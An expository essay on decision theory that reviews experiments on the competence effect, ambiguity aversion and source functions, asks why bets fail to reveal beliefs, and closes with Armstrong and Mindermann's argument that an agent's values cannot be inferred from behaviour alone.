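The idea also explains a preference between two bets whose odds are equally vague. Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to imagine a share picked at random from the newspaper, and offered them $5 for correctly guessing either whether its price would rise or fall the next day or whether it had risen or fallen the day before. 67% preferred to guess about the next day. The idea accounts for this because someone who guesses about the day before may already be wrong about a fact that other people know.

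A simpler explanation is habit. People generally do better in situations they understand, so they may learn to prefer them, and keep preferring them even when an experimenter has made the odds equal. Heath and Tversky mention this possibility but consider credit and blame more important. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right, because both predict a preference for familiar subjects.

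An experimenter could try to separate the credit-and-blame explanation from the habit explanation by changing who finds out the result. If people care about credit and blame, their preference for betting on what they know should weaken when nobody, including themselves, will learn whether a particular guess was right. If the preference is a habit, it should persist in that case but fade when people bet repeatedly and see that their favourite subject wins less often than the lottery. People who enjoy taking credit might keep betting on their subject anyway.

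Some evidence suggests that blame matters. Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations of why people avoid ambiguous lotteries and found that only one affected choices, namely that people expect others to evaluate their decision and so pick the option that is easiest to justify. Weller (2022), in *Self‐affirmation reduces uncertainty aversion for potential gains*, reports a result that may bear on how people judge themselves. Self-affirmation usually means thinking about one's important values, and a person with a more secure self-image may have less to fear from a wrong guess. Both findings concern why people avoid uncertainty, so they do little to explain why experts seek it out in their own subject.

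Experts may also enjoy the subject. If, as Golman and colleagues propose, betting draws attention to an unanswered question, a fan could prefer to bet on football because football is pleasant to think about. That preference should remain even if the fan would never learn the result.

### Skill, control and chance

Many of Heath and Tversky's comparisons asked people to choose between betting on their own judgement and betting on a lottery. People might prefer their own judgement because they like having some control over the result, whether or not they feel competent. The reason for the ambiguity might also affect their choice. In *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments to separate these factors.

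The first experiment offered 47 students a hypothetical choice between two games with a $100 prize. In one, a computer drew a number and the student had a 70% chance of winning. In the other, the student had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on popular culture, a subject that similar students generally felt they knew well. The computer would pick either a quiz that about 50% of students passed or one that 90% passed. Although the average pass rate was also 70%, 33 of the 47 chose the computer draw. A liking for familiar subjects evidently doesn't always outweigh a dislike of ambiguity, at least when the ambiguity comes from outside the person. However, the experiment had no comparison group with an unambiguous quiz, so it can't show how much the ambiguity contributed to students' reluctance to choose the quiz.

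Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues (2022), in *Attributions for ambiguity in a treatment‐decision context can create ambiguity aversion*, concluded that people could either avoid or seek an ambiguous medical treatment, depending on why they believed it was ambiguous.

In the second experiment, 153 students took ten knowledge tests and received made-up scores averaging 60%. They then picked one of three games with a real $5 prize:

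- 24 chose a game of pure chance, with odds somewhere between 48% and 73%.
- 89 chose a quiz with one question from each test, which they would win by getting 60% right.
- 40 chose a similar quiz in which the computer might take several questions from one test and none from another, so that their chance of winning could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

If the students had picked at random, about 102 would have chosen a quiz, and 129 did. They also mostly chose quizzes for another person with the same scores, so neither wanting personal control nor wanting credit for one's own knowledge can be the whole explanation. But Klein and colleagues had told the students that their chances in the more predictable quiz were high, and some may have picked it simply because they thought they were more likely to win.

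The third experiment is weaker evidence for the competence hypothesis. Of 250 students, 157 chose one of two games that depended on their skill at spotting spelling errors, and 93 chose a game of chance. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened by chance. If students had picked at random among the three games, about 167 would have chosen a skill game. Those who expected a higher score were more likely to choose a skill game, which suggests that how likely they thought they were to win mattered.

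Of the 157 participants, 109 chose to compete against the average of all earlier participants, and 48 against the previous participant, whose ability was unknown. Klein and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity aversion. It might also be good judgement, since a student who expects to score a little above average is more likely to beat the average than to beat a stranger who could be excellent.

Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, make a stronger case for control, which they define as being able to improve one's chances by learning. Their participants first answered questions, such as which of two US states had more people, and rated their confidence. One group then decided whether to bet on each answer. The other group saw what looked like bets on random numbers, but the computer secretly used their earlier answers to decide whether they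 won. The stated odds and the actual results were therefore comparable in the two groups. People accepted 75.8% of the bets on their answers and 55.5% of the apparently random ones. In a repeat with 185 people, the figures were 71.9% and 45.6%. Participants played only for points.

The difference appeared at every level of confidence, even though these were some of the harder topics that Goodie and Young used. They also compared five topics on which average accuracy ranged from 69% to 86%. Groups with easier topics accepted more bets, but they were also more confident, and at equal confidence the more accurate groups did not consistently accept more bets. This fails to replicate the competence effect only if accuracy is a good guide to how competent people feel. Each person also saw only one topic, so nobody could compare a topic they knew well with one they knew poorly.

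Goodie and Young suspect that the experiment on football and politics exaggerated the effect. Fewer than a quarter of the students whom Heath and Tversky screened qualified for it, and those who did may have felt unusually ignorant of their weak subject. But control alone doesn't explain the prices in the fifth experiment, because a student could look up the distance from Beijing to Bangkok as easily as the distance from New York to San Francisco, and couldn't change either.

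*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022) improved on how these earlier experiments measured belief. After 58 students took a reasoning test, the experimenters found the score at which each student was equally happy to bet on doing better or doing worse. Both bets concerned the student's own performance, so a general liking for such bets would cancel out, and the student must have thought the two results equally likely. The experimenters then asked what chance of winning would make a lottery as attractive as a bet on reaching that score. A student with no preference between lotteries and bets on their own performance should have answered 50%, but the average answer was 69%. For scores that the students thought they had a 25% chance of reaching, the average was 50%.

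In an online follow-up, people who felt more competent were more willing to bet on their rank against others, even after the analysis controlled for age, gender, education and the difficulty of the test. The evidence was weaker for bets on their score, and came only from the group that took the hard test. So feeling competent seems to have some effect of its own, but a smaller and less consistent one than the early experiments suggested.

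These bets paid only when the students did well, so the students may have liked them partly because they were betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that people may bet on themselves because they want control or like to make positive statements about themselves. This would fit the reluctance of Heath and Tversky's students to bet that their own answers were wrong.

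People don't always prefer to bet on themselves, however. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, revisits a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people voted on whether a bonus should depend on performance or on a lottery. When the task was difficult and money was at stake, most voted for the lottery. They may have expected to do worse than others, or they may have disliked betting on a skill they felt they lacked. The results for the hard test in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* favour the first explanation. Participants who took that test underestimated their rank by about 11 percentile points on average, but on the whole they neither liked nor disliked betting on it.

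### Investors, executives and drivers

Heath and Tversky suggested that the competence effect might explain why some investors hold shares in only a few companies, presumably familiar ones, even though spreading their money more widely would be safer. Portfolios alone can't confirm this, because investors may expect the companies they know to do better. Alternatively, knowledge may make an investment seem less uncertain without changing how the investor feels about uncertainty, which would fit the earlier finding that financially literate investors perceive less ambiguity.

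Knowledge may also reduce loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more heavily than equal gains. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, studied five samples totalling 17,720 people and found that those with more knowledge and experience of a domain were less loss averse. This could encourage people to invest in what they know, but it can't explain Heath and Tversky's results, since their bets paid either a prize or nothing.

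A 1956 study of bus drivers, cited by Goodie and Young, fits the control hypothesis better than the competence hypothesis. Novice and experienced drivers were about equally willing to attempt risky manoeuvres. If competence were what mattered, the experienced drivers should have been willing to take more risks at the same judged chance of success.

Some chief executives hold on to stock options in their own companies for longer than seems wise. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* describes how economists have inferred from this delay that these executives are too optimistic about their companies' prospects. But an executive with realistic expectations might wait just as long if they would rather bet on the company they run than on an equally promising one they know little about.

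## Source and comparison effects: why equal odds are valued unequally

An executive who would rather bet on their own company than on an equally promising one is treating the two companies as different sources of uncertainty. A source of uncertainty is a group of events produced by the same mechanism, such as draws from one box of balls, results in one football league or daily movements of one share index. With Ellsberg's boxes, people readily swap a bet on red for a bet on green from the same box, but they won't swap a bet on the known box for one on the unknown box. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2011) bases a method of measurement on this contrast. A person can have ordinary probabilities within each source, even if no single set of probabilities explains their choices between sources.

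A source effect is a difference in how a person values two bets that they think are equally likely to win. "Source" here means the source of uncertainty, not a source of information. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the weather is the source of uncertainty and the forecaster is a source of information about it. Someone who distrusts the forecaster may settle on 50% instead, but that is a change of belief, not a source effect.

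### Disliking a source and being insensitive to it

Source preference means liking bets on one source more than bets on another at every probability. Wakker's *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* gives a test for it. A person prefers the known box to the unknown one as a source if they would rather use the known box both to bet on red and to bet against red, which is the pattern Ellsberg described.

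Source sensitivity is how strongly a person's willingness to bet responds to changes in probability. Someone with little sensitivity to a source treats most of its events as a "maybe". Raising their chance of winning from 40% to 60% hardly changes what they would pay for the bet, but raising it from 95% to certainty changes it a lot. Wakker suggests that this comes from the limits of perception and thinking, because levels of likelihood are harder to tell apart when the probabilities are unknown.

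Suppose a person takes known odds at face value. The table shows the decision weights they might give to a second source if dislike of that source lowers every probability by 10 percentage points, if insensitivity moves every probability 40% of the way towards an even chance, and if both apply.

| Probability of winning | Known odds | Dislike only | Insensitivity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
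| 20% | 20% | 10% | 32% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% |

Dislike of ambiguity makes both a bet on an event and the opposite bet less attractive, so the weights for 20% and 80% add up to only 80%. Insensitivity to likelihood makes the unlikely bet more attractive and the likely one less so, and the weights still add up to 100%. When a person has both, their effects almost cancel out for an unlikely win and reinforce each other for a likely one. This could help explain why people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely but often accept or even seek it when a gain is unlikely. An experimenter who tested only even chances would detect only the dislike.

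Insensitivity also shows up when someone widens a bet. Suppose the insensitive person in the table values a bet that tomorrow will be warmer than 25°C like a known 40% chance, and a bet that it will be warmer than 20°C like a known 55% chance. Adding the range from 20°C to 25°C raises the equivalent known chance by only 15 percentage points, yet they would value a bet on that range alone like a known 35% chance. According to Wakker, several experiments have found this kind of pattern, but Ellsberg's box with three colours is an exception, because black and yellow are more attractive together than their separate values suggest.

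### Pricing bets together and apart

Heath and Tversky suggested that people avoid bets that make them feel ignorant. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that this feeling depends on a comparison, either with a less ambiguous bet or with a better-informed person. Under this comparative ignorance hypothesis, someone who considers the unknown box alone estimates the chance of winning and pays little attention to how much evidence supports the estimate. The lack of evidence starts to matter only when they also consider the known box.

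*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes the best-known test, by Fox and Tversky. They asked 141 Stanford undergraduates for the most they would pay for a ticket that might win $100 in a draw from a bag of 100 poker chips. The clear bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the vague bag held red and black chips in an unknown proportion. One group priced both tickets, and two other groups priced one each.

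| Who priced the tickets | Clear bag | Vague bag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group priced both | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |
| Separate groups priced one each | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |

An economist with only the first row would conclude that these students strongly disliked ambiguity, while one with only the second would conclude that they didn't mind it. Comparison raised the price of the clear ticket by $6.40 but lowered the price of the vague one by only $3.57, so the students had no fixed price even for a bet with known odds.

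Golman and colleagues say their model, in which betting draws attention to missing information, can explain this effect too. Presumably, the missing information is harder to ignore when the other bag is fully described.

Later experiments did not consistently reproduce Fox and Tversky's finding that ambiguity aversion disappears when people price the bets separately. In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, Chow and Sarin (2001), like Fox and Tversky, found a larger gap between the prices for known and unknown odds when people priced the bets together. But people who priced them separately still paid more for the known odds. Chow and Sarin concluded that the complete disappearance of ambiguity aversion was more fragile than Fox and Tversky had supposed.

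Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large gap without any comparison between the bags. They gave questionnaires to 97 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course at Carnegie Mellon University, and the first question closely followed Fox and Tversky's separate pricing, with a $55 prize. Students who started with the clear bag offered $15.33 on average, and those who started with the vague bag offered $5.42. A second pair of groups, with a slightly different questionnaire, offered $13.65 and $6.40. Arlo-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each version, so differences between the classes may have contributed to the gap, but it was large in both pairs.

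Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, found no sign that comparison mattered. They asked 93 students at the University of Newcastle for the smallest sum they would accept in exchange for a chance to win £10. Clear bets gave the exact number of winning balls out of 100, while vague bets gave a range centred on the same number, such as 80 to 100 instead of 90. At 90%, students who saw both kinds of bet gave median values of £8.50 for the clear bet and £8.00 for the vague one, while students who saw only one kind gave £8.00 and £6.00. The hypothesis predicts a larger gap among students who saw both, but from 40% to 95% the gap between the medians was always larger among those who saw only one. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

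Dolan and Jones suggest that comparison widens the gap only when people who price one kind of bet also know about the other kind, as they did in some earlier experiments but not in this one. They acknowledge that this would be a strange result for a hypothesis about noticing one's ignorance, because people who know about both bets should be able to compare them anyway. Alternatively, the vague bets in this experiment may have invited a comparison by themselves, since the computer displayed the known and unknown balls next to each other. Fox and Tversky had expected some ambiguity aversion in isolation when a single description mixes clear and vague probabilities. But this could explain only why the gap remained in isolation, not why comparison failed to widen it.

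Fox and Tversky could also reply more generally, because they had warned that someone shown only the unknown box may think of a 50–50 box without prompting, especially if they have met the problem before. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can attribute any gap that appears when people see only one box to a comparison that nobody observed. To test the reply, an experimenter would need separate evidence of whether a person had made the comparison.

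The weaker claim, that comparison enlarges the gap, has better support than the claim that the gap disappears without comparison. Fox and Tversky's experiments and Chow and Sarin's support it, and *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2011) cites two others that found less ambiguity aversion when people evaluated bets separately. Dolan and Jones's result is an exception. Arlo-Costa and Helzner's first question doesn't test the weaker claim, because it measured the gap only in isolation. People who judge options side by side, as labellers do in RLHF, may therefore show a stronger attitude to uncertainty than if they judged one option at a time.

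### A different curve for each source

A two-stage model describes source effects more precisely. In the first stage, a person forms a probability P(E) for an event E. In the second, they convert it into a decision weight using a source function, which is a curve that depends on the source s. A bet that pays x if E happens and nothing otherwise is then worth

wₛ(P(E)) × U(x),

where wₛ is the source function and the utility of receiving nothing is 0. Every source function starts at 0 for an impossible event and rises to 1 for a certain one. Subjective expected utility is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines, so that every weight equals the probability. Under probabilistic sophistication the curve may bend, but all sources share the same one. Ellsberg's boxes require at least two curves.

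Psychologists who used earlier versions of the model took P(E) from the probabilities people stated, which need not add up to 1 across all possible events. Abdellaoui and colleagues infer P(E) from choices within a single source. Wakker splits the second stage in two. A person first adjusts their belief for how they feel about the source, then makes the same adjustment they would make to known odds.

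In their first experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues gave 67 students two boxes of eight balls. The known box held one ball in each of eight colours. The unknown box held balls in the same colours, but some colours might appear several times and others might be missing. The students chose between sure sums of money and bets that paid €25 if a ball drawn from one of the boxes was one of a given set of colours. The experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen decision for each student. Within each box, the students valued bets on the same number of colours about equally, so the experimenters took their probability for each colour to be one in eight. They removed one student whose choices did not fit this pattern. The median decision weights were as follows.

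| Winning colours | Probability | Known box | Unknown box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The experimenters found that utility was close to proportional to money. If it is exactly proportional, a student with these median weights values the known box with seven winning colours at 0.94 × €25 = €23.50 and the unknown box at 0.82 × €25 = €20.50. The €3 difference comes from the source alone, because the prize and the probability are the same. With one winning colour, the student values both boxes at 0.19 × €25 = €4.75.

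Under the Ramsey–Savage method, seven colours from the unknown box would match a known chance of roughly 80%, since the known box has a weight of 0.75 at 75% and 0.94 at 87.5%. An economist would infer that the student puts the chance at 80%, when the student actually puts it at 87.5%. She would correctly infer 12.5% for the one remaining colour, so her two estimates would add up to about 92%.

The gap between the boxes was statistically significant only when the chance of winning was above 50%. At 50%, the case Ellsberg made famous, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The students were less sensitive to probability and more pessimistic with the unknown box, and these two effects offset each other for unlikely wins, as the earlier table illustrated. Individuals varied a lot, and some sought ambiguity.

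The second experiment used uncertainty from everyday life. Its 62 students bet up to €1,000 on the French share index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a different remote country for each student. To find a student's probabilities, the experimenters looked for the temperature at which the student was equally willing to bet on a warmer or a colder day, and so must have thought the two equally likely. They split each half in the same way to get events with a probability of a quarter, then split those to get events with a probability of an eighth.

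Abdellaoui and colleagues summarised each source function by fitting a straight line to it. The insensitivity index is 1 minus the slope of this line, and the pessimism index is twice the amount by which the line falls below 0.5 at a probability of 50%. Someone who takes probabilities at face value scores 0 on both, and a negative pessimism index means optimism. The person with both attitudes in the earlier table would score 0.4 for insensitivity and 0.2 for pessimism. The next table gives both indices for the average curves of the students who had a chance of real payment.

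| Source | Insensitivity | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Temperature in Paris | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| French share index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Temperature in a remote country | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The students were significantly more pessimistic about each of the three natural sources than about known odds. They gave the remote temperatures less weight than known odds at every probability tested, but gave Paris temperatures less weight only above 50%. This fits the competence effect if the students knew more about the weather in Paris than in the remote country. The differences in insensitivity were not significant once the researchers corrected for repeated measurements. Only half of the students had a chance of real payment. The other half made hypothetical choices and showed no significant differences between sources. So the evidence that each source has its own curve is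 good for the boxes, but for everyday sources this experiment provides only about 30 people's choices.

Source functions may explain why many investors favour shares from their own country even when they expect foreign shares to do equally well. They can also lead an observer to think wrongly that someone ignored new evidence, because a person who is insensitive to a source will change their bets only a little even when the evidence changes their probabilities.

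A forecaster can be a source of uncertainty because the forecast may be wrong. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* describes a laboratory experiment that compared financial forecasts by human analysts and machine-learning systems. Participants were ambiguity seeking to a similar degree for both, and similarly insensitive to changes in how likely the forecast was to be accurate. But they expected the machine to be more accurate, and this predicted greater trust in it. Someone who saw only that participants relied more on the machine might have assumed they were more comfortable with that kind of uncertainty, when the difference was in their beliefs about accuracy.

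*Measuring natural source dependence* points out that some scales for ambiguity attitudes also reflect attitudes to risk and that others have no direct interpretation, so comparing indexes across sources can mislead. In *Source Theory*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison, the p-matcher. For each probability in one source, it gives the probability in another source that would make a bet equally attractive. For the student with the median weights, the p-matcher from the unknown box to the known box leaves 12.5% unchanged but turns 50% into about 46% and 87.5% into about 80%. Baillon and colleagues prove that one source is preferred to another exactly when the p-matcher shows a disadvantage for the other at every probability, and that insensitivity corresponds to a p-matcher that is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

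Their theory also proves which patterns of preference justify source functions, which empirical researchers had used for years without such a proof. The central condition is that ambiguity must be uniform within a source, so that a person's choices among bets on that source depend only on the prizes and their probabilities. Ellsberg's box with three colours fails this condition because only the number of red balls is known, so researchers have to treat it as a combination of two sources. Baillon and colleagues also note that the probabilities in their theory may be subjective beliefs or merely a mathematical device. They can be interpreted as the beliefs of an imaginary twin who has the same attitude to risk as the person but no attitude to ambiguity.

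### When choosing and pricing disagree

All these measurements assume that a person's preference between two bets is the same however an experimenter asks about it. Trautmann and colleagues tested this with two boxes of 40 balls. One box held 20 red and 20 black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Students picked a colour, chose which box to bet on for a €50 prize, and wrote down on the same sheet the most they would pay for each bet. In the first experiment, 22 of the 59 students chose the unknown box. On average, these 22 offered €9.50 for the bet they had chosen and €12.25 for the one they had rejected.

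| How the students valued each bet | Chose the unknown box | Of these, valued the known box more highly |
|---|---|---|
| Buying price, hypothetical | 22 of 59 | 11 |
| Buying price, some students paid for real | 15 of 74 | 6 |
| Buying price, every student's choice of box paid | 17 of 63 | 9 |
| Series of choices between the bet and a sure sum | 26 of 79 | 2 |
| Selling price | 27 of 89 | 5 |

Careless answers should produce mistakes in both directions, but of the 142 students in the first three experiments who chose the known box, only one offered more for the unknown one. Trautmann and colleagues interviewed the nine students who reversed their preference in the third experiment and pointed out the inconsistency, but none wanted to change their answers. They were willing to take a chance on the unknown box, but not to pay as much for it as for the known one.

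The interviews suggested an explanation. People price the known box first, because it is easier, and then compare the unknown box with it. If both boxes would win or both would lose, it doesn't matter which one the person has. If only the unknown box would win, having it instead of the known box is a gain of €50, and if only the known box would win, it is a loss of €50. Suppose each of these four combinations has a probability of one quarter and losses weigh twice as much as gains. The unknown box is then worth ¼ × €50 − ¼ × €100 = −€12.50 relative to the known box, so even someone with no aversion to ambiguity gives it a lower price. When people choose between the boxes instead of pricing them, they start with nothing and neither box can make them worse off, so loss aversion has no effect.

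The last two rows of the table support this account. When people chose between a bet and a series of sure sums, they had no reason to use the other box as a reference point, and the reversals almost disappeared. When people imagined selling a bet on the unknown box, they may have used that bet as the reference point instead, and reversals were also less common. Trautmann and colleagues conclude that side-by-side buying prices exaggerate ambiguity aversion for everyone, including people whose prices and choices agree.

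If that is right, loss aversion may have produced part of the gap that Fox and Tversky found when students priced both bags. It may also help explain why Dolan and Jones, who asked for selling prices, found no wider gap when students saw both bets, although Fox and Tversky's second experiment used a similar pricing procedure and did find one. But using the clear bag as a reference point should lower the vague ticket's price without raising the clear ticket's, and most of the gap in Fox and Tversky's experiment came from students offering more for the clear ticket.

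## Why choices alone do not separate values from beliefs and attitudes

Heath and Tversky's students offered an average of $7.12 for a bet that paid $15 on a familiar fact, and $5.96 for the same bet on an unfamiliar one. These prices show that the students preferred to bet on familiar facts, but not why. If they valued money in proportion to its amount, and each price equals the weight they gave to winning times the value they placed on it, the difference could come from the value of winning, from their beliefs about their chance of winning, or from decision weights that differed from those beliefs.

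| Explanation | Familiar facts | Unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Winning has a different value, and its average probability is 0.5 | Worth $14.24 | Worth $11.92 |
| Winning is worth $15, but seems less likely | Average probability 0.47 | Average probability 0.40 |
| Winning is worth $15, but has a lower decision weight | Average weight 0.47 | Average weight 0.40 |

The experiment can rule out an explanation based on beliefs alone, because the bets came in opposite pairs. One bet in each pair had to win, so if the prices reflected only beliefs, the two should add up to $15. They added up to $14.24 for the familiar facts and $11.92 for the unfamiliar ones, so the implied probabilities added up to 0.95 and 0.79 instead of 1.

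Different students priced the two sides of each question, so no individual gave contradictory prices. The argument depends on the groups having similar beliefs on average. A chance difference between groups is unlikely to explain the result, because the familiar facts had the higher average price in 11 of the 12 problems. In five problems, the median price was higher for one side of the familiar question and at least as high for the other, and the reverse never happened.

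The other two explanations both remain possible because they can predict identical prices. One student might multiply the probability of winning by $11.92, while another reduces that probability by about a fifth and then multiplies it by $15. Both will offer the same amount for every bet on an unfamiliar fact.

Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people bet for credit as well as money, which changes what winning and losing are worth to them. If pride at being right is worth *a* dollars and embarrassment at being wrong is as bad as losing *b* dollars, two opposite bets have an average value of ($15 + *a* − *b*)/2. The prices then imply that embarrassment outweighed pride by $3.08 for the unfamiliar facts and by $0.76 for the familiar ones, but they don't show how much of either the students felt. The students also priced a bet on a coin toss at $7, below its expected value of $7.50. A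 coin toss should bring neither pride nor embarrassment, so something else probably lowered all the prices a little.

Changing the prize could help distinguish the two explanations. If embarrassment is equivalent to losing a fixed $3.08, doubling the prize to $30 should raise the average price for the unfamiliar facts to $13.46. If the decision weight stays at 0.40, the price should only double, to $11.92. But people may be more embarrassed by losing a larger prize, and if embarrassment grows in proportion to the prize, the two explanations again predict the same price.

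The difference matters to anyone who chooses on a student's behalf. Suppose a friend can give the student either a 42% chance of winning $15 on a familiar question or a 50% chance of winning $15 on an unfamiliar one. If winning is worth $14.24 to the student on the familiar question and $11.92 on the unfamiliar one, the two bets are about equally good. If winning is worth $15 on both and only the decision weights differ, the 50% chance is better for the student, unless the weights themselves reflect something the student wants.

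### Can a bet reveal a belief?

Heath and Tversky concluded that it is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible" to derive people's beliefs from their bets. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Inferring a belief from a bet requires assuming that, for a given prize, people's willingness to bet depends only on how likely they think they are to win.
2. The competence effect violates this assumption, since feeling knowledgeable can also make people more willing to bet.
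3. Allowing for how sure people are of their estimates does not rescue the assumption, as the experiment on football and politics showed.
4. Different beliefs can therefore produce the same willingness to bet, and an observer can't recover the belief without knowing how the person feels about the subject.

A critic could challenge the second step because much of the evidence for it relies on the probabilities people state, and perhaps only their bets reveal what they believe. Heath and Tversky reply by pointing to their students' overconfidence. They also argue that when a payment rule rewards accuracy, stating a probability is another kind of bet. But feelings about a subject could distort this kind of bet too. The prices are better evidence because nobody had to state a probability.

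The conclusion is most convincing when an observer compares bets on different subjects. Within one subject, a person may feel equally competent about an event and its opposite, so an observer can compare those two bets instead. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes such a procedure. A person names a number q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, the person wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the event happens. Otherwise, they win $1 with probability r if it does not happen.

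Someone who thinks the event has probability P expects the bet on it to win with probability P(1 − r) and the bet against it to win with probability (1 − P)r. The bet on the event is better exactly when r is below P, so the person does best by setting q equal to P.

Because both bets concern the same event, some of the person's attitude to it cancels out, but insensitivity does not. If someone gives both red and green from Ellsberg's unknown box a decision weight of 0.4, the procedure correctly finds a probability of 0.5. The person in the earlier example who disliked a source and was insensitive to it gave an 80% event a weight of 0.58 and its opposite a weight of 0.22. If the known chances multiply these weights, that person will choose q = 0.58/(0.58 + 0.22) = 0.725 instead of 0.8. The procedure would find 0.275 for the opposite event, so checking that the two answers add up to 1 would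 not reveal the error.

### When money is worth more in some circumstances

Even when a person has no feelings about uncertainty, their bets can mislead if the value of the prize to them depends on what happens. Economists call this state-dependent utility, where a state is one of the ways the world might turn out.

Suppose a voter thinks the mayor has an even chance of re-election. The mayor has promised generous benefits, so an extra $100 would matter more to the voter if the mayor lost. Say the $100 is worth 1 if the mayor wins and 1.5 if the mayor loses. A bet that pays $100 if the mayor wins is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn has the same probability p of paying out whoever wins the election, so it is worth p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 1.25p. The voter is indifferent between the two bets when p is 0.4, so an economist using the Ramsey–Savage method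 concludes that the voter gives the mayor a 40% chance.

The usual check, whether the implied probabilities of opposite bets add up to 1, won't catch this mistake. A bet against the mayor is worth 0.75, which matches a box with 60% red balls, so the implied probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 and they pass. The voter's stated probabilities are also coherent, but they differ from the ones the bets imply. In the pricing experiment, the implied probabilities did not add up to 1, which at least showed that something was wrong.

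Choices like the voter's depend only on each event's probability multiplied by the value of the prize if that event happens. The voter's two products are 0.5 and 0.75, a ratio of 2 to 3. A voter who gives the mayor a two-thirds chance but values the money three times as much after a defeat has the same ratio, and so does one who gives the mayor a 40% chance and values the money equally in both cases. No bet on the election for this prize can distinguish these three voters. Similarly, someone who buys little disability insurance may think disability unlikely, or may expect to have less use for money if it happens.

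Savage's theory avoids the problem by treating the value of a prize as the same in every state. But as the economist Edi Karni has stressed, a person can obey Savage's axioms even if their utilities differ between states, as the voter in the example could. The economist Jacques Drèze explored how to learn more by observing people who can influence what happens. For example, comparing how hard the voter campaigns for the mayor with and without a bet on the result could reveal something about what the money is worth to the voter after a victory.

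Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their procedure needs the same assumption as Savage's theory, that a dollar is worth the same to a person whichever event occurs. They argue that this assumption is often reasonable. Hardly anyone values a dollar more because a coin landed heads. The assumption is much less safe for elections, illnesses and business failures, because these can change what people need.

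### Any behaviour fits any set of values

So far, the competing explanations have all described a fairly sensible person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without assuming that people are sensible at all. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. It turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R) and must work out p and R from it.

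Without further assumptions, a person's values cannbe inferred from their choices alone. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) that produces that policy whatever the reward. Every reward function therefore fits the behaviour perfectly. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

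A machine that acts on such a guess could do great harm. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Take the patient who always picks treatment A. Three such explanations are:

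- The patient wants nothing, and picks A out of a fixed habit that no desire could change.
- The patient wants only to do whatever they in fact do. Picking A has a reward of 1, anything else has a reward of 0, and the patient always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The patient wants to avoid doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these planner–reward pairs degenerate. They use Kolmogorov complexity to compare how simple these pairs are with how simple other explanations are. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The proof has three steps.

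1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit the behaviour can get the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra program, so K(π) is at most slightly greater than K(p, R).
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with another short program. For example, the reward function that values whatever the person does just checks whether an action matches the policy. So the complexity of each degenerate pair is at most slightly greater than K(π).
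3. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly greater than that of any pair that fits, including the true one.

The opposite of the true reward can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose we change the true planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward before using it, and then give it the true reward with its sign reversed. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Reversing a sign takes very little code, so a model of a person who pursues their goals with ordinary human biases is about as simple as a model of one who wants exactly the opposite and fails in all the corresponding ways.

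Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner must contain a great deal of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human irrationality would have to include the size of each such effect.

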